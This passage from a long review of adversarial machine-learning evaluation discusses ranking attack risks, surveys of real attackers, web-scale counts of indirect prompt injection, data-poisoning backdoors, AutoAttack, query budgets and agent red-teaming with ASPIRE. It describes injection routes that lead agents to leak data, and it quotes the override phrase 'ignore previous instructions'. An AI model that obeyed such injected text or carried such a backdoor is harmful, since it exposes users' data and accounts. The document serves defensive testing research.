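| Evasion by trial and error | 0.1 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Backdoor through poisoned data | 0.01 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Model extraction | 0.1 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The feasibility of the backdoor is the product of 0.1 for altering the training data, 0.2 for getting past checks on that data and 0.5 for activating the backdoor. A team with time for only one class would choose evasion.

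However, FRAME's likelihood is the chance that an attack works if someone tries it. If the company thinks someone is ten times as likely to try extraction as evasion, extraction should rank first, but FRAME has no input for that estimate. Its list of attacks also has no separate entry for prompt injection or jailbreaks, so a team defending an agent would have to add them.

### How well tested is FRAME?

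Developers and researchers who worked on six real systems, including an email security filter and a model that ranks product reviews, filled in the questionnaire. They then saw the attacks FRAME ranked highest and said whether they agreed. Three experts on attacks also discussed the results and rated them 9 out of 10 for accuracy on average.

For the review system, the attacker was someone posing as a buyer. FRAME gave trial-and-error evasion the highest risk score, 5.98, and gave attacks that slow the system a much lower score, 2.85. The developers agreed with this ranking because manipulated reviews could mislead buyers unnoticed, whereas people would quickly notice delays.

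This is weak evidence, because everyone saw the ranking before judging it, and a plausible list is easy to agree with. The evidence would be stronger if the experts had written their own rankings first. The study also didn't compare the rankings with attacks that later happened.

The success rates have problems too. ChatGPT extracted them from publications, and Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy score of 0.8 out of 1. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, and attacks that aim to slow down or disrupt a system make up only 4% of the records. A team ranking such an attack on a text system may therefore get an estimate based on systems very unlike its own.

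Shapira and colleagues also show how an owner could update the ranking after adding a defence. They multiply an attack's old risk score by its success rate against the defended model, so a score of 6 becomes 1.8 if the attack now succeeds 30% of the time. But the old score already includes a success rate. If that rate was 60%, the defence has halved the risk, and the new score should be 3. The new rates also come from published tests, which may have used weak attacks.

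### What real attackers do

To estimate how likely an attack is, a team needs to know what attackers do outside laboratories. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. Its cases include 100 phishing pages designed to evade detection and entries from a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors.

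The argument is strongest where attackers can't easily study the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it, and they can't change one property of the traffic without affecting others. The paper cites Apruzzese et al.'s observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. This suggests that such attacks are rare but doesn't prove it, because a company that finds a strange file or connection can rarely tell how the attacker designed it.

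Attackers who don't compute gradients may still carry out evasion attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a malware author who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, rather than using gradients to choose them. A team that accepts Apruzzese and colleagues' argument should therefore keep evasion in its study but test versions that take little effort. It may also use gradients to quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker could discover by trial and error.

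Attackers can also bypass the model. Anderson's *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* describes an exercise in which a Microsoft team attacked the company's own machine-learning systems. He concludes that ordinary measures such as access control and permissions remained the most important protection. If an attacker can steal a password and change the model's output directly, a defence against altered inputs does little to lower the overall risk.

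### What practitioners report

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used a survey of 271 practitioners to compare the six most studied attacks with how companies use machine learning. They found that all six threat models applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that few real attackers would have. This is a reason to change the attacker's assumed access before dropping an attack class. For instance, a poisoning study could replace an attacker who knows the entire training set with one who can only add to it.

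Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report a newer and much smaller survey in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They asked 12 professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about attacks on machine learning. Those with education or work experience in security were more concerned, but Kakkad and colleagues found no such link for a background in machine learning.

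The difference is less clear than it sounds. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if none exists, was 0.035 for work in security and 0.056 for work in machine learning. These values are nearly the same, though they fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold of 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited just 12 people, some of them through a conference for women in cybersecurity, and ran several such tests on them, which makes a chance result more likely.

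The study's academic group, students at Carnegie Mellon University, tried security puzzles about data poisoning, and the puzzles engaged their interest. The two groups answered different questions, so the study can't show whether academics and professionals would rank attacks differently. But its result for professionals raises a concern about FRAME, which relies on the owner's answers. If people without security training underestimate how easily an outsider could alter the training data, FRAME will rank poisoning too low.

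### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Prompt injection is now documented well enough to compare opinions about it with recorded cases. Damianakis and Psounis list three working exploits that the vendors confirmed. EchoLeak exposed data in Microsoft 365 Copilot, another exploit let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and the third took over a user's account through a browser with a built-in agent. These cases show that serious harm is possible, but not how often criminals attempt it.

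*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measures how common injections are on the public web. The three researchers and a colleague searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 collection by Common Crawl, a web archive. They then removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches using automatic grouping and manual review. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

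Searches of two other databases raised the total to 15,387. The table shows their apparent purposes. A host is roughly a website, and one injection can have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
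| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Website owners wrote most of the injections, often to stop AI systems from copying their pages. The disruptive injections were mainly instructions to produce nonsense, such as random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instructions in fewer than 2% of 5,200 trials, although small models given plain text did so 8% of the time. The models had no tools, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

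Data theft is the rarest of the attackers' goals in these counts, but the confirmed exploits suggest it should rank first, because stealing data or taking over an account does far more harm than making a model print random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues also note that rare injections aimed at customer-support agents could have serious consequences, since these agents may have access to customer data. Counting pages rather than hosts can also overstate how widespread a practice is. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

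The scan is also a poor guide to which wordings attackers use. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections directly told the model to change its task, but they had searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They acknowledge they may have missed disguised, non-English or new attacks, as well as pages that show an injection only to AI agents. The search covered public pages, so it would not have found injections in private email.

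Google (2026) also searched Common Crawl and got many false alarms from research papers and security articles. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google found a relative increase of 32% in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors, and none used the advanced strategies described in recent research.

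A rise of 32% could mean 132 malicious pages instead of 100, or 132,000 instead of 100,000. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google did not estimate how common injections are on the web as a whole. The increase is a reason to repeat the measurement, but a team can't use it to calculate the chance of an attack.

The sources also differ on how organised the attackers are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint's researchers thought that identical templates on several sites suggested organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues' results weaken this inference, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, and many of those were defensive, so website owners may be copying from one another.

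### How one finding can change a ranking

Researchers often assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. If that share is 0.1%, the attacker needs a million poisoned documents in a dataset of one billion, and ten million in a dataset of ten billion. On this assumption, large models are safer because developers train them on more data, and a team could reasonably rank poisoning low.

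In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly et al. (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

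An individual could write 250 web pages, so the company might raise its score for altering the training data in the small ranking above from 0.1 to 0.4. This would raise the backdoor's feasibility from 0.01 to 0.04, its rescaled feasibility from 0.50 to 0.65, and its risk from 2.4 to 3.1. Poisoning would then rank above evasion, even though the company's system has not changed.

How far to raise the score is a matter of judgement. The attacker still has to get the pages into the training data, and the developer may filter them out. Producing gibberish is also less harmful than, say, secretly inserting flaws into computer code, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model to do that. It also doesn't show that the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The finding removes one reason for ranking poisoning low, but it isn't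 evidence that anyone is doing it.

### The case for starting from incidents

Unlike laboratory success rates, incidents show which attacks people have a motive to carry out. They also help a team avoid defending against implausible attackers, the problem that led Gilmer and colleagues to ask for a convincing example of each threat. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors are resource-intensive and bring little benefit.

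Incident records contain only attacks somebody noticed. A customer will probably report a chatbot that prints random numbers, but may never realise that a hidden instruction made it recommend a particular product. Disruption will therefore look more common, relative to manipulation, than it is.

Records also lag behind what attackers could do. Before Souly and colleagues published their result, a lack of recorded poisoning incidents might have meant that the attack was too hard. Now it could equally mean that attackers haven't yet tried the easier version, or that nobody has detected it. SecurityWeek quotes Google's researchers as expecting web injections to grow soon in scale and complexity.

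The most serious problem for a defence study is that attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, and a new defence can change which method that is. Suppose 90 of every 100 recorded attacks are plain injections and 10 are disguised, and a filter stops all the plain ones but none of the disguised ones. It would stop 90% of attacks in a test on the recorded mixture, but none if attackers responded by disguising everything. The recorded mixture would then be accurate for the undefended system but not for the system the team plans to release.

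### The case for the worst case

Worst-case testing does not depend on past behaviour, which makes it particularly valuable for a system that will stay in use for years or that its owner can't easily update. It also allows for attacks becoming easier to carry out. Once someone publishes a program for a difficult attack, other people can carry it out without the skill needed to invent it.

Possible attacks far outnumber likely ones. A team might spend months studying an attacker who knows every parameter of a private model, while a real intruder gets in with a stolen password. Harm is also easy to exaggerate, because almost any attack can lead to disaster in an elaborate enough story. Without some estimate of likelihood, the team would have no reason to cover one such attack rather than another.

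The choice of attack classes should depend on the purpose of the study. A company that wants to reduce its losses this year should start with attacks that have already occurred, then add any that its new defence would make more attractive. Researchers who claim that a defence resists every attack within a threat model need to test the worst case, even if no criminal would use it.

A company can also use worst-case thinking to decide how far to trust its estimates. In the scam-filter example, the risk from poisoning was between $500 and $5,000, depending on an unknown probability, while the risk from rewording was $1,800. The shop can't justify leaving out poisoning on those figures. If the loss from poisoning were $10,000 instead of $1 million, the risk would be $5 to $50, and the shop could leave poisoning out without knowing the exact probability.

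## Dividing a fixed budget among attacks

A team that has ranked attack classes by risk knows which matter most, but not how much effort to put into each. It shouldn't use all its queries on the top class, because the first 1,000 may find nearly all the weaknesses that class can expose. This is an allocation problem in which the team divides Q queries among the attacks to expose as many weaknesses as possible. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, where queries take little compute and results are easy to measure.

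### AutoAttack: the same four attacks for every defence

The simplest solution is to give every defence the same attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed set called AutoAttack because they thought researchers were using badly tuned attacks that were too alike. Its four attacks keep the same settings throughout:

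- APGD, a version of Projected Gradient Descent that adjusts its own step size, runs once for 100 steps. It tries to increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD with a different loss runs nine times for 100 steps, each time aiming for a different wrong label.
- FAB runs nine times for 100 steps and looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes without using gradients.

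APGD adjusts the step size automatically, so researchers no longer have to choose it, which they often did badly. It starts with large steps to explore widely. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps helped or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far.

The second loss guards against a different failure. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 1,000 could cause this without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio, which AutoAttack adapts for its nine targeted runs:

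loss = −(correct label's score − best wrong label's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct label scores 9 and the next two labels score 6 and 3, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the loss.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models under each attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255.

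| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Pang et al. | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao et al. | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the first model, one attack caused almost all the drop in accuracy, and the other three lowered it by only another 0.01 points. On the third, FAB never succeeded and the gradient-free Square Attack did best. Square Attack's 5,000 queries are a precaution, since a team can't tell in advance which kind of model it has. They are nearly useless on a model like the first but prevent a serious error on one like the third.

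AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of every model tested except one. That model's earlier evaluation ran Projected Gradient Descent from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps in total, and found an accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack found 52.84% with far less computation.

AutoAttack was an advance because the result no longer depended on how well each researcher tuned the attacks, and readers could compare defences that had faced the same test. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. Scionis and colleagues object that a team can't run it with less computing power to get a rough estimate, or with more to get a better one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated the choice of attacks, but Scionis and colleagues note that it divides the steps among attacks for only one value of ε.

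### Why no single attack deserves the whole budget

A team might hope to find the best attack and use nothing else. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested this idea by taking well-known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They had four losses, three ways of deciding which parts of the input to change, three norms and four methods of taking steps. An attack could also start from a random point or not, and could rewrite the input so that its values always stayed within the valid range or not. This gives

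4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks,

of which 568 were new.

To compare the 576 attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues recorded the lowest model accuracy that any of them achieved at each permitted size of change. They call this reference the Pareto Ensemble Attack. It is theoretical because nobody knows which attack will do best at a given size without running them all. They ranked each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the reference, so an attack that is close to the best at every size ranks above one that is the best at a few sizes and does badly at others.

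No attack was the best at every size, and the rankings changed with the norm, the data and the model. On seven datasets, including phishing websites, network traffic, malware and images, attacks that did well under ℓ₀ often did badly under ℓ∞. Rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any other dataset. Under ℓ∞, however, rankings carried over almost perfectly from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing, and similarly well between two datasets of network traffic.

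For a defence study, the most worrying change in attack rankings came from adversarial training. In one test on handwritten digits under ℓ₂, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. A team that chose its attacks by testing them on an undefended model would have picked some of the weakest attacks against the defended one.

An attack's rank also depends on how it is scored. DeepFool and FAB sharply reduced accuracy on the digits with tiny changes, but neither pushed it below 1%. When attacks were ranked only by the size of change needed to get below 1%, these two came 136th and 137th out of 192 under ℓ₂, although they were among the best at most sizes.

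### An index of how good an attack is

Developers of new attacks usually report that their attacks beat earlier ones, but they use different settings and numbers of queries. *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks under the same maximum number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. It also scores how close each attack comes to the best known result.

Scionis and colleagues use this index with attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model. For each image, they take the smallest change that any attack in their collection found. From the sizes of these changes they calculate robust accuracy at each ε, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier. The frontier can take each image's result from a different attack, whereas the Pareto Ensemble Attack uses one attack for all inputs at a given size.

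If ε₀ is the point at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, the index for an attack is

index = (ordinary accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ordinary accuracy × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the frontier everywhere. The following table applies the index to invented numbers for three attacks on a model that labels four images correctly. It shows the smallest change found on each image, with anything above 10 counted as 10.

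| Attack | Queries | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 45% |
| A | 200 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 55% |
| B | 100 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| B | 200 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 55% |
| C | 100 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| C | 200 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 40% |

The frontier consists of the smallest numbers in each column, which are 4, 4, 2 and 10. It reaches zero accuracy at 10. Because the model labels every image correctly without an attack, the area under a curve equals the average distance. This is 5 for the frontier and 7.75 for attack A with 100 queries, so A's index is (10 − 7.75) / (10 − 5) = 45%.

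### The greedy rule

The index scores attacks individually, but a team needs a good combination. Scionis and colleagues look for the allocation of queries with the highest combined index, given a total of Q queries and a limit of 1,000 per attack run. They average the index over a set of training models so the allocation doesn't depend on one defence.

There are too many possible allocations to check them all. One attack can have 15 runs on each image: one ordinary run, five from random starting points and nine aimed at particular wrong labels. If each run can receive from zero to 1,000 queries in steps of 100, that attack alone has 11^15, or about 4 × 10^15, possible allocations, though a few extra rules exclude some of them.

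Instead, they start with nothing and repeatedly choose the increase with the largest gain for its cost:

gain per query = (index after the increase − index before it) / queries added

They stop when the budget runs out or no affordable increase helps. In the invented example, a team with 300 queries would proceed as follows:

1. The first 100 queries would add 45 points for A, 40 for B and 25 for C. Going straight to 200 queries would add at most 27.5 points per 100. The team gives A 100 queries.
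2. B's first 100 queries would now add nothing, because A has already found changes at least as small on every image. Another 100 for A would add 10 points, and 100 for C would add 25. The team gives C 100 queries, which brings the index to 70%.
3. Another 100 queries would add 15 points for C and 10 for A. The team gives them to C and finishes at 85%.

Dividing the queries equally among the three attacks would have given only 70%. B gets no queries, although it was second-best on its own with 100 queries, and C gets the most, although it was the weakest. A team that has scored its attack classes for risk could also weight the gains by those scores.

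The greedy rule doesn't always find the best allocation. With 500 queries, it would next give A another 100, which raises the index to 95%. That would leave 100 queries, but B needs 200 to improve the result. Giving 100 to A and 200 each to B and C would have raised the index to 100%.

### How well the greedy allocations worked

Scionis and colleagues fitted allocations to 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. They used budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and built each larger allocation by extending the smaller one. A team can therefore start with 4,000 queries per image and continue the same run if it needs a better estimate.

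The table shows the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the greedy allocation matched or beat AutoAttack. The first two results columns use the index, which covers the whole curve, and the last two use robust accuracy at the single ε normally used with AutoAttack.

| Norm | Index, 4,000 queries | Index, 12,000 queries | Accuracy, 4,000 queries | Accuracy, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
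| ℓ₁ | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ₂ | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The index favours the greedy allocations, because Scionis and colleagues designed them to maximise it, whereas AutoAttack targets one ε at a time. At the ε it targets, AutoAttack did better on most models under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, though only by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The greedy allocations' clearest success was under ℓ₂, where they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack with 12,000 queries.

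The two methods also used different numbers of queries. AutoAttack skips an image once an attack has broken it, so it used about 200 queries per image on the weakest models and up to 7,566 on the strongest, which is fewer than either of the larger greedy budgets. The 4,000-query results are more persuasive, because the greedy allocation found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all seven of the held-out models under ℓ₂ where AutoAttack used more than 5,800 queries per image.

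Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries modestly raised the average index on held-out models, from 97.8% to 98.9% under ℓ₁ and from 99.3% to 99.6% under ℓ∞. The allocations put far more queries into depth than breadth. Under ℓ₀, for example, the smallest allocation gives 3,200 of its 4,000 queries to one attack, mostly to repeat it from new starting points, and divides the remaining 800 between two others.

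### When each attempt is a full agent run

An attempt on an agent takes much more computation than a query to an image classifier, because the agent has to read the user's request, call tools and take actions, which may require many passes through a language model. A team with a fixed budget can therefore make fewer attempts and has to choose each one more carefully.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) divides attack attempts between two language models. It keeps a map of the routes by which an attacker's text might cause harm, such as from a calendar entry, through the agent's planning, to an outgoing email, and records which routes have worked, which have failed and which are untested. One model, the Explore expert, proposes tests of new routes and new kinds of harm. The other, the Exploit expert, repairs attempts that nearly worked and varies those that succeeded. Each expert proposes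 up to eight tests per round for eight rounds.

He, Mitra and colleagues defined a unique vulnerability as a distinct combination of harm, injection method and entry point that succeeded at least once. They compared the full system with versions that used only one expert. Gemini 3.7 Flash was both the attacker and the target.

| Version | Share of tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
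| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploitation alone had a higher success rate than exploration alone but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. If each version had run 220 tests, exploration would have had 88 successes, nearly all of which revealed a new vulnerability. Exploitation would have had about 100 successes, or roughly four for each vulnerability it found. A team that judged its attacks by success rate would move its budget towards exploitation and find fewer vulnerabilities.

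A developer who intends to fix each weakness needs a long list of them, but repeated successes are useful for learning how reliably an attacker can use a particular weakness, which requires testing it several times. Using both experts gave the best results, which suggests that some promising routes work only after further effort. AutoPI likewise combines a broad sweep with repeated attempts to improve failed injections.

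The comparison has some weaknesses. The exploit-only version could work only on ideas from an initial analysis of the agent, so its design partly explains its narrow results. He, Mitra and colleagues also don't say whether the three versions ran the same number of tests. If each expert always proposed eight tests per round, the full system ran twice as many as exploration alone, and 15 extra vulnerabilities would be a small gain for doubling the tests.

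ASPIRE's success rates are also hard to compare with those of other attackers. ASPIRE chooses both the user's harmless request and the injection, while two automated attackers in the same study were given fixed requests and succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. Some of the difference may come from choosing the request rather than from better use of the budget.

The measure of success can change which defence looks better. ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo was 42.0% against agents with PIGuard and 51.0% against agents with MELON. But it found more unique vulnerabilities with PIGuard (84) than with MELON (78).

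### Costs that a query count leaves out

Measuring a budget in attempts or tokens can rank attacks differently from measuring it in money. On AgentDojo, ASPIRE used about 135,000 tokens per vulnerability with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and about 194,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini cost $0.51 per vulnerability, while Luna cost $0.23 because its tokens were cheaper. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more complicated, the costs rose to $2.00 with Gemini and $0.68 with Luna.

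A step of one attack can require much more computation than a step of another. The original version of FAB needs gradients for every label at every step, which is impractical for datasets with many labels, so Croce and Hein used a version that considers one wrong label at a time. For defences that make random choices, they averaged 20 gradient calculations at each step of APGD and tested each change in Square Attack 20 times. They also cut Square Attack from 5,000 steps to 1,000 for these defences to save time.

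Sheatsley and colleagues include time in the attacker's costs:

cost = size of the change + θ × computing time

The formula scores an attack by adding the size of the change it finds to its running time multiplied by θ, the weight given to time. A lower score is better for the attacker. Suppose one attack finds a change of size 0.2 in three seconds and another finds a change of size 0.3 in one second. If θ is zero, the first ranks higher. If θ is 0.1, their scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second ranks higher. With the same θ on a computer ten times as fast, the scores would be 0.23 and 0.31, and the first would rank higher again. The formula is useful for checking whether a ranking depends on speed, but a value of θ is hard to interpret without knowing the units and the hardware. The formula also describes the attacker's budget, not the researchers'.

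For many studies, the main resource to budget is the researchers' time. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind the 2018 re-evaluation of ICLR defences spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them. At that rate, a team with 60 working days would spend 50 rebuilding a defence and ten attacking it. If the designers had released working code and trained models, the team could attack six defences in the same 60 days.

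Sometimes the team can't get the model. Croce and Hein asked designers for models that weren't public, but several didn't reply or couldn't supply even the code. When only the code was available, Croce and Hein had to retrain the model themselves. If a company offers its system only through a paid service, testers must also pay for every attempt.

The cost of human attackers is particularly hard to estimate. The prize money in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, for instance, doesn't include the organisers' work or the unpaid time of contestants who won nothing. People also learn as they go, so an expert may find nothing in the first ten hours and a successful attack in the next two. A rule based only on the gain from the next small increase would therefore stop too early.

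A team can include some of these costs in the greedy rule by dividing the expected gain from an increase by its full price, including the work needed to set up a new attack. Suppose 500 more runs of an existing attack would cost $500 and probably break two more cases, at $250 per case. A new attack class might need $1,500 of programming and $500 of runs but break ten more cases, at $200 each. The new class is the better purchase, even though the team must spend $1,500 before the first run. These gains are guesses until the team has tried the new attack, and inaccurate guesses could lead it to choose the wrong option.

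### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to spend the whole budget. It makes studies easy to compare, but it can waste effort or end a search too soon. Sheatsley and colleagues gave every attack 1,000 steps, although most converged in under 100. ASPIRE stops after eight rounds, whether or not it is still finding new weaknesses.

A team can instead stop an attack when it no longer improves, but the team needs to know why the improvement stopped. Croce and Hein found that Projected Gradient Descent with a fixed step size soon levels off, often at a poor result. APGD's steps depend on the total budget, so with a larger budget it explores for longer and improves more slowly at first, but reaches a better result in the end. A team that checks convergence by doubling the number of steps should therefore restart APGD with the larger budget instead of continuing the old run.

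A team can sometimes stop testing early because more testing can't change its decision. Scionis and colleagues describe a team that has tested its current defence with 12,000 queries per image and is considering a replacement. The team first tests the replacement with 4,000 queries per image. If the replacement's accuracy is already lower than the current defence's at every ε, the team can reject it, because further attacks can't raise its accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, this would save two-thirds of the queries needed to test the replacement fully.

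The team can use this rule to reject a replacement early, but not to accept one, because a replacement that looks better after 4,000 queries may look worse after 12,000. A rejection shows only that the replacement can't beat the current defence's existing result. It doesn't prove that the current defence is stronger, since a new attack might lower that defence's accuracy below the replacement's.

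For agents, one option is to track how often a successful attack reveals a new weakness. If 18 of the last 20 successes did, many weaknesses probably remain. If only two did, the search is mostly finding known weaknesses again, but this happens sooner when the search is narrow. The exploit-only version of ASPIRE might have seemed finished after finding 24 vulnerabilities, when exploration alone could find 81. Repeated findings are therefore a good reason to try a different search method before stopping.

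### What a fitted allocation is optimal for

An allocation is optimal only for the attacks and models used to fit it. The attack frontier is the best result in one collection of attacks, not the true worst case. In the invented example, suppose someone adds a fourth attack that fools the model on image 1 with a change of size 1. The frontier improves, and A's index with 100 queries falls from 45% to 39%, although A itself hasn't changed.

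In the study by Scionis and colleagues, the average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the training models and the held-out ones, which is encouraging. But all 30 models used adversarial training, and seven of the 13 held-out models share a source and a dataset with at least one training model. The results therefore show that the allocations work on defences similar to the training models. Given the changes in ranking that Sheatsley and colleagues found, teams have reason not to expect the same results on other kinds of defence.

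The collection also contains only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably test defences with obfuscated gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks. The error could be large without them. The best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack left Xiao et al.'s model with 32.3% accuracy, while Square Attack, which is black-box, left it with 20.4%.

Fitting an allocation also takes a lot of computation. To compare all the options, Scionis and colleagues first had to run every attack in the collection on the training models. With 15 runs of 1,000 queries each, a single attack could need 15,000 queries per image, or 255 million for 1,000 images and 17 models. That much computation is worthwhile if many teams reuse the result, but not for a team that will test one defence once.

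A team can borrow a published allocation if its own defence resembles the ones used to derive that allocation. It should still keep part of its budget for attacks that the allocation leaves out, especially those that work differently. A greedy rule fitted only to models like Carmon et al.'s would probably drop Square Attack, because it adds almost nothing on those models.

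## A scoping exercise from first question to written claim

Most research on how to divide effort among attacks is about image classifiers, so a team testing an agent has to make most of its choices by judgement. The example below goes through those choices in order. Its researchers, defence and results are all invented.

Two researchers have eight weeks and an allowance of 40,000 runs of an email assistant that its developer sells to businesses. The assistant reads mail from outside the user's company, answers questions about it, sends replies and keeps notes in a long-term memory. The defence is a filter, a small language model that deletes any passage it classifies as an instruction to the assistant. The filter checks only outside mail, one email at a time, and anyone can download it. Chang and colleagues say that an assistant like this one faces very different injections from a tool that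 summarises a single document.

### Writing the claim first

The researchers begin by writing the claim they hope to publish: "With the filter on, an outsider who can only send email succeeds in at most 6 of 60 test scenarios, whether the harm comes at once or in a later session." Each scenario pairs an ordinary request, such as summarising the morning's mail, with an attacker's goal, such as getting a copy of a contract.

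In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends the same order to developers, who first state what the safeguards must achieve and then gather evidence. A developer can start from its usage policy. If the policy forbids cyber attacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. AISI also wants the developer to name the threat actors and any assumptions. The guidance is about people who misuse a model, but this step also works for outsiders who hijack someone else's assistant. But tests can't show that safeguards prevent every attack, so the researchers' claim includes a number.

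They also fix the versions of the filter and the assistant. If the developers changed the filter in week five, the attacks from the first four weeks would have tested a different defence.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker can send several emails and write anything in their subject, body, formatting and text attachments. They can try drafts on their own copy of the filter as often as they like. They can also rent an account with the assistant and practise on it. They can't choose the user's requests, see the assistant's parameters, alter its training data or send mail from an account inside the user's company.

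A user might become suspicious after three strange emails, but the attacker can use the rented account to test hundreds of versions in private and send only the best. The researchers therefore don't limit attempts to the number of emails a user would tolerate.

These limits rule out poisoning, white-box attacks on the assistant and mail from inside accounts. The assistant reads only text, so the researchers also exclude attacks that put instructions in images or audio. They keep attacks on memory, because the assistant could store a rule from an outside email and later treat it as trusted, giving an outsider the advantages of an inside account.

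### From candidate classes to six trials

The researchers draw up their candidates from Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions. They add the six wording classes of the PIAtlas taxonomy, because a filter that reads text may depend heavily on wording. They then merge categories that this filter should treat alike:

- Hidden and visible text. The filter and the assistant both receive the raw email, so white text on a white background is as plain to the filter as black text. Chang and colleagues warn that no category is harder to detect in every system. A human reviewer may miss an instruction in a web page's code that a detector reading the code would find.
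- Conditional and unconditional attacks within one session. The filter doesn't do trial runs, so a condition shouldn't help the attacker. The researchers are less sure of this, and plan a check on 30 scenarios.
- Attacks that preserve the user's task and attacks that disrupt it. The filter never looks at the task. The researchers test only attacks meant to preserve it, since a user who gets the expected answer is less likely to notice anything wrong.

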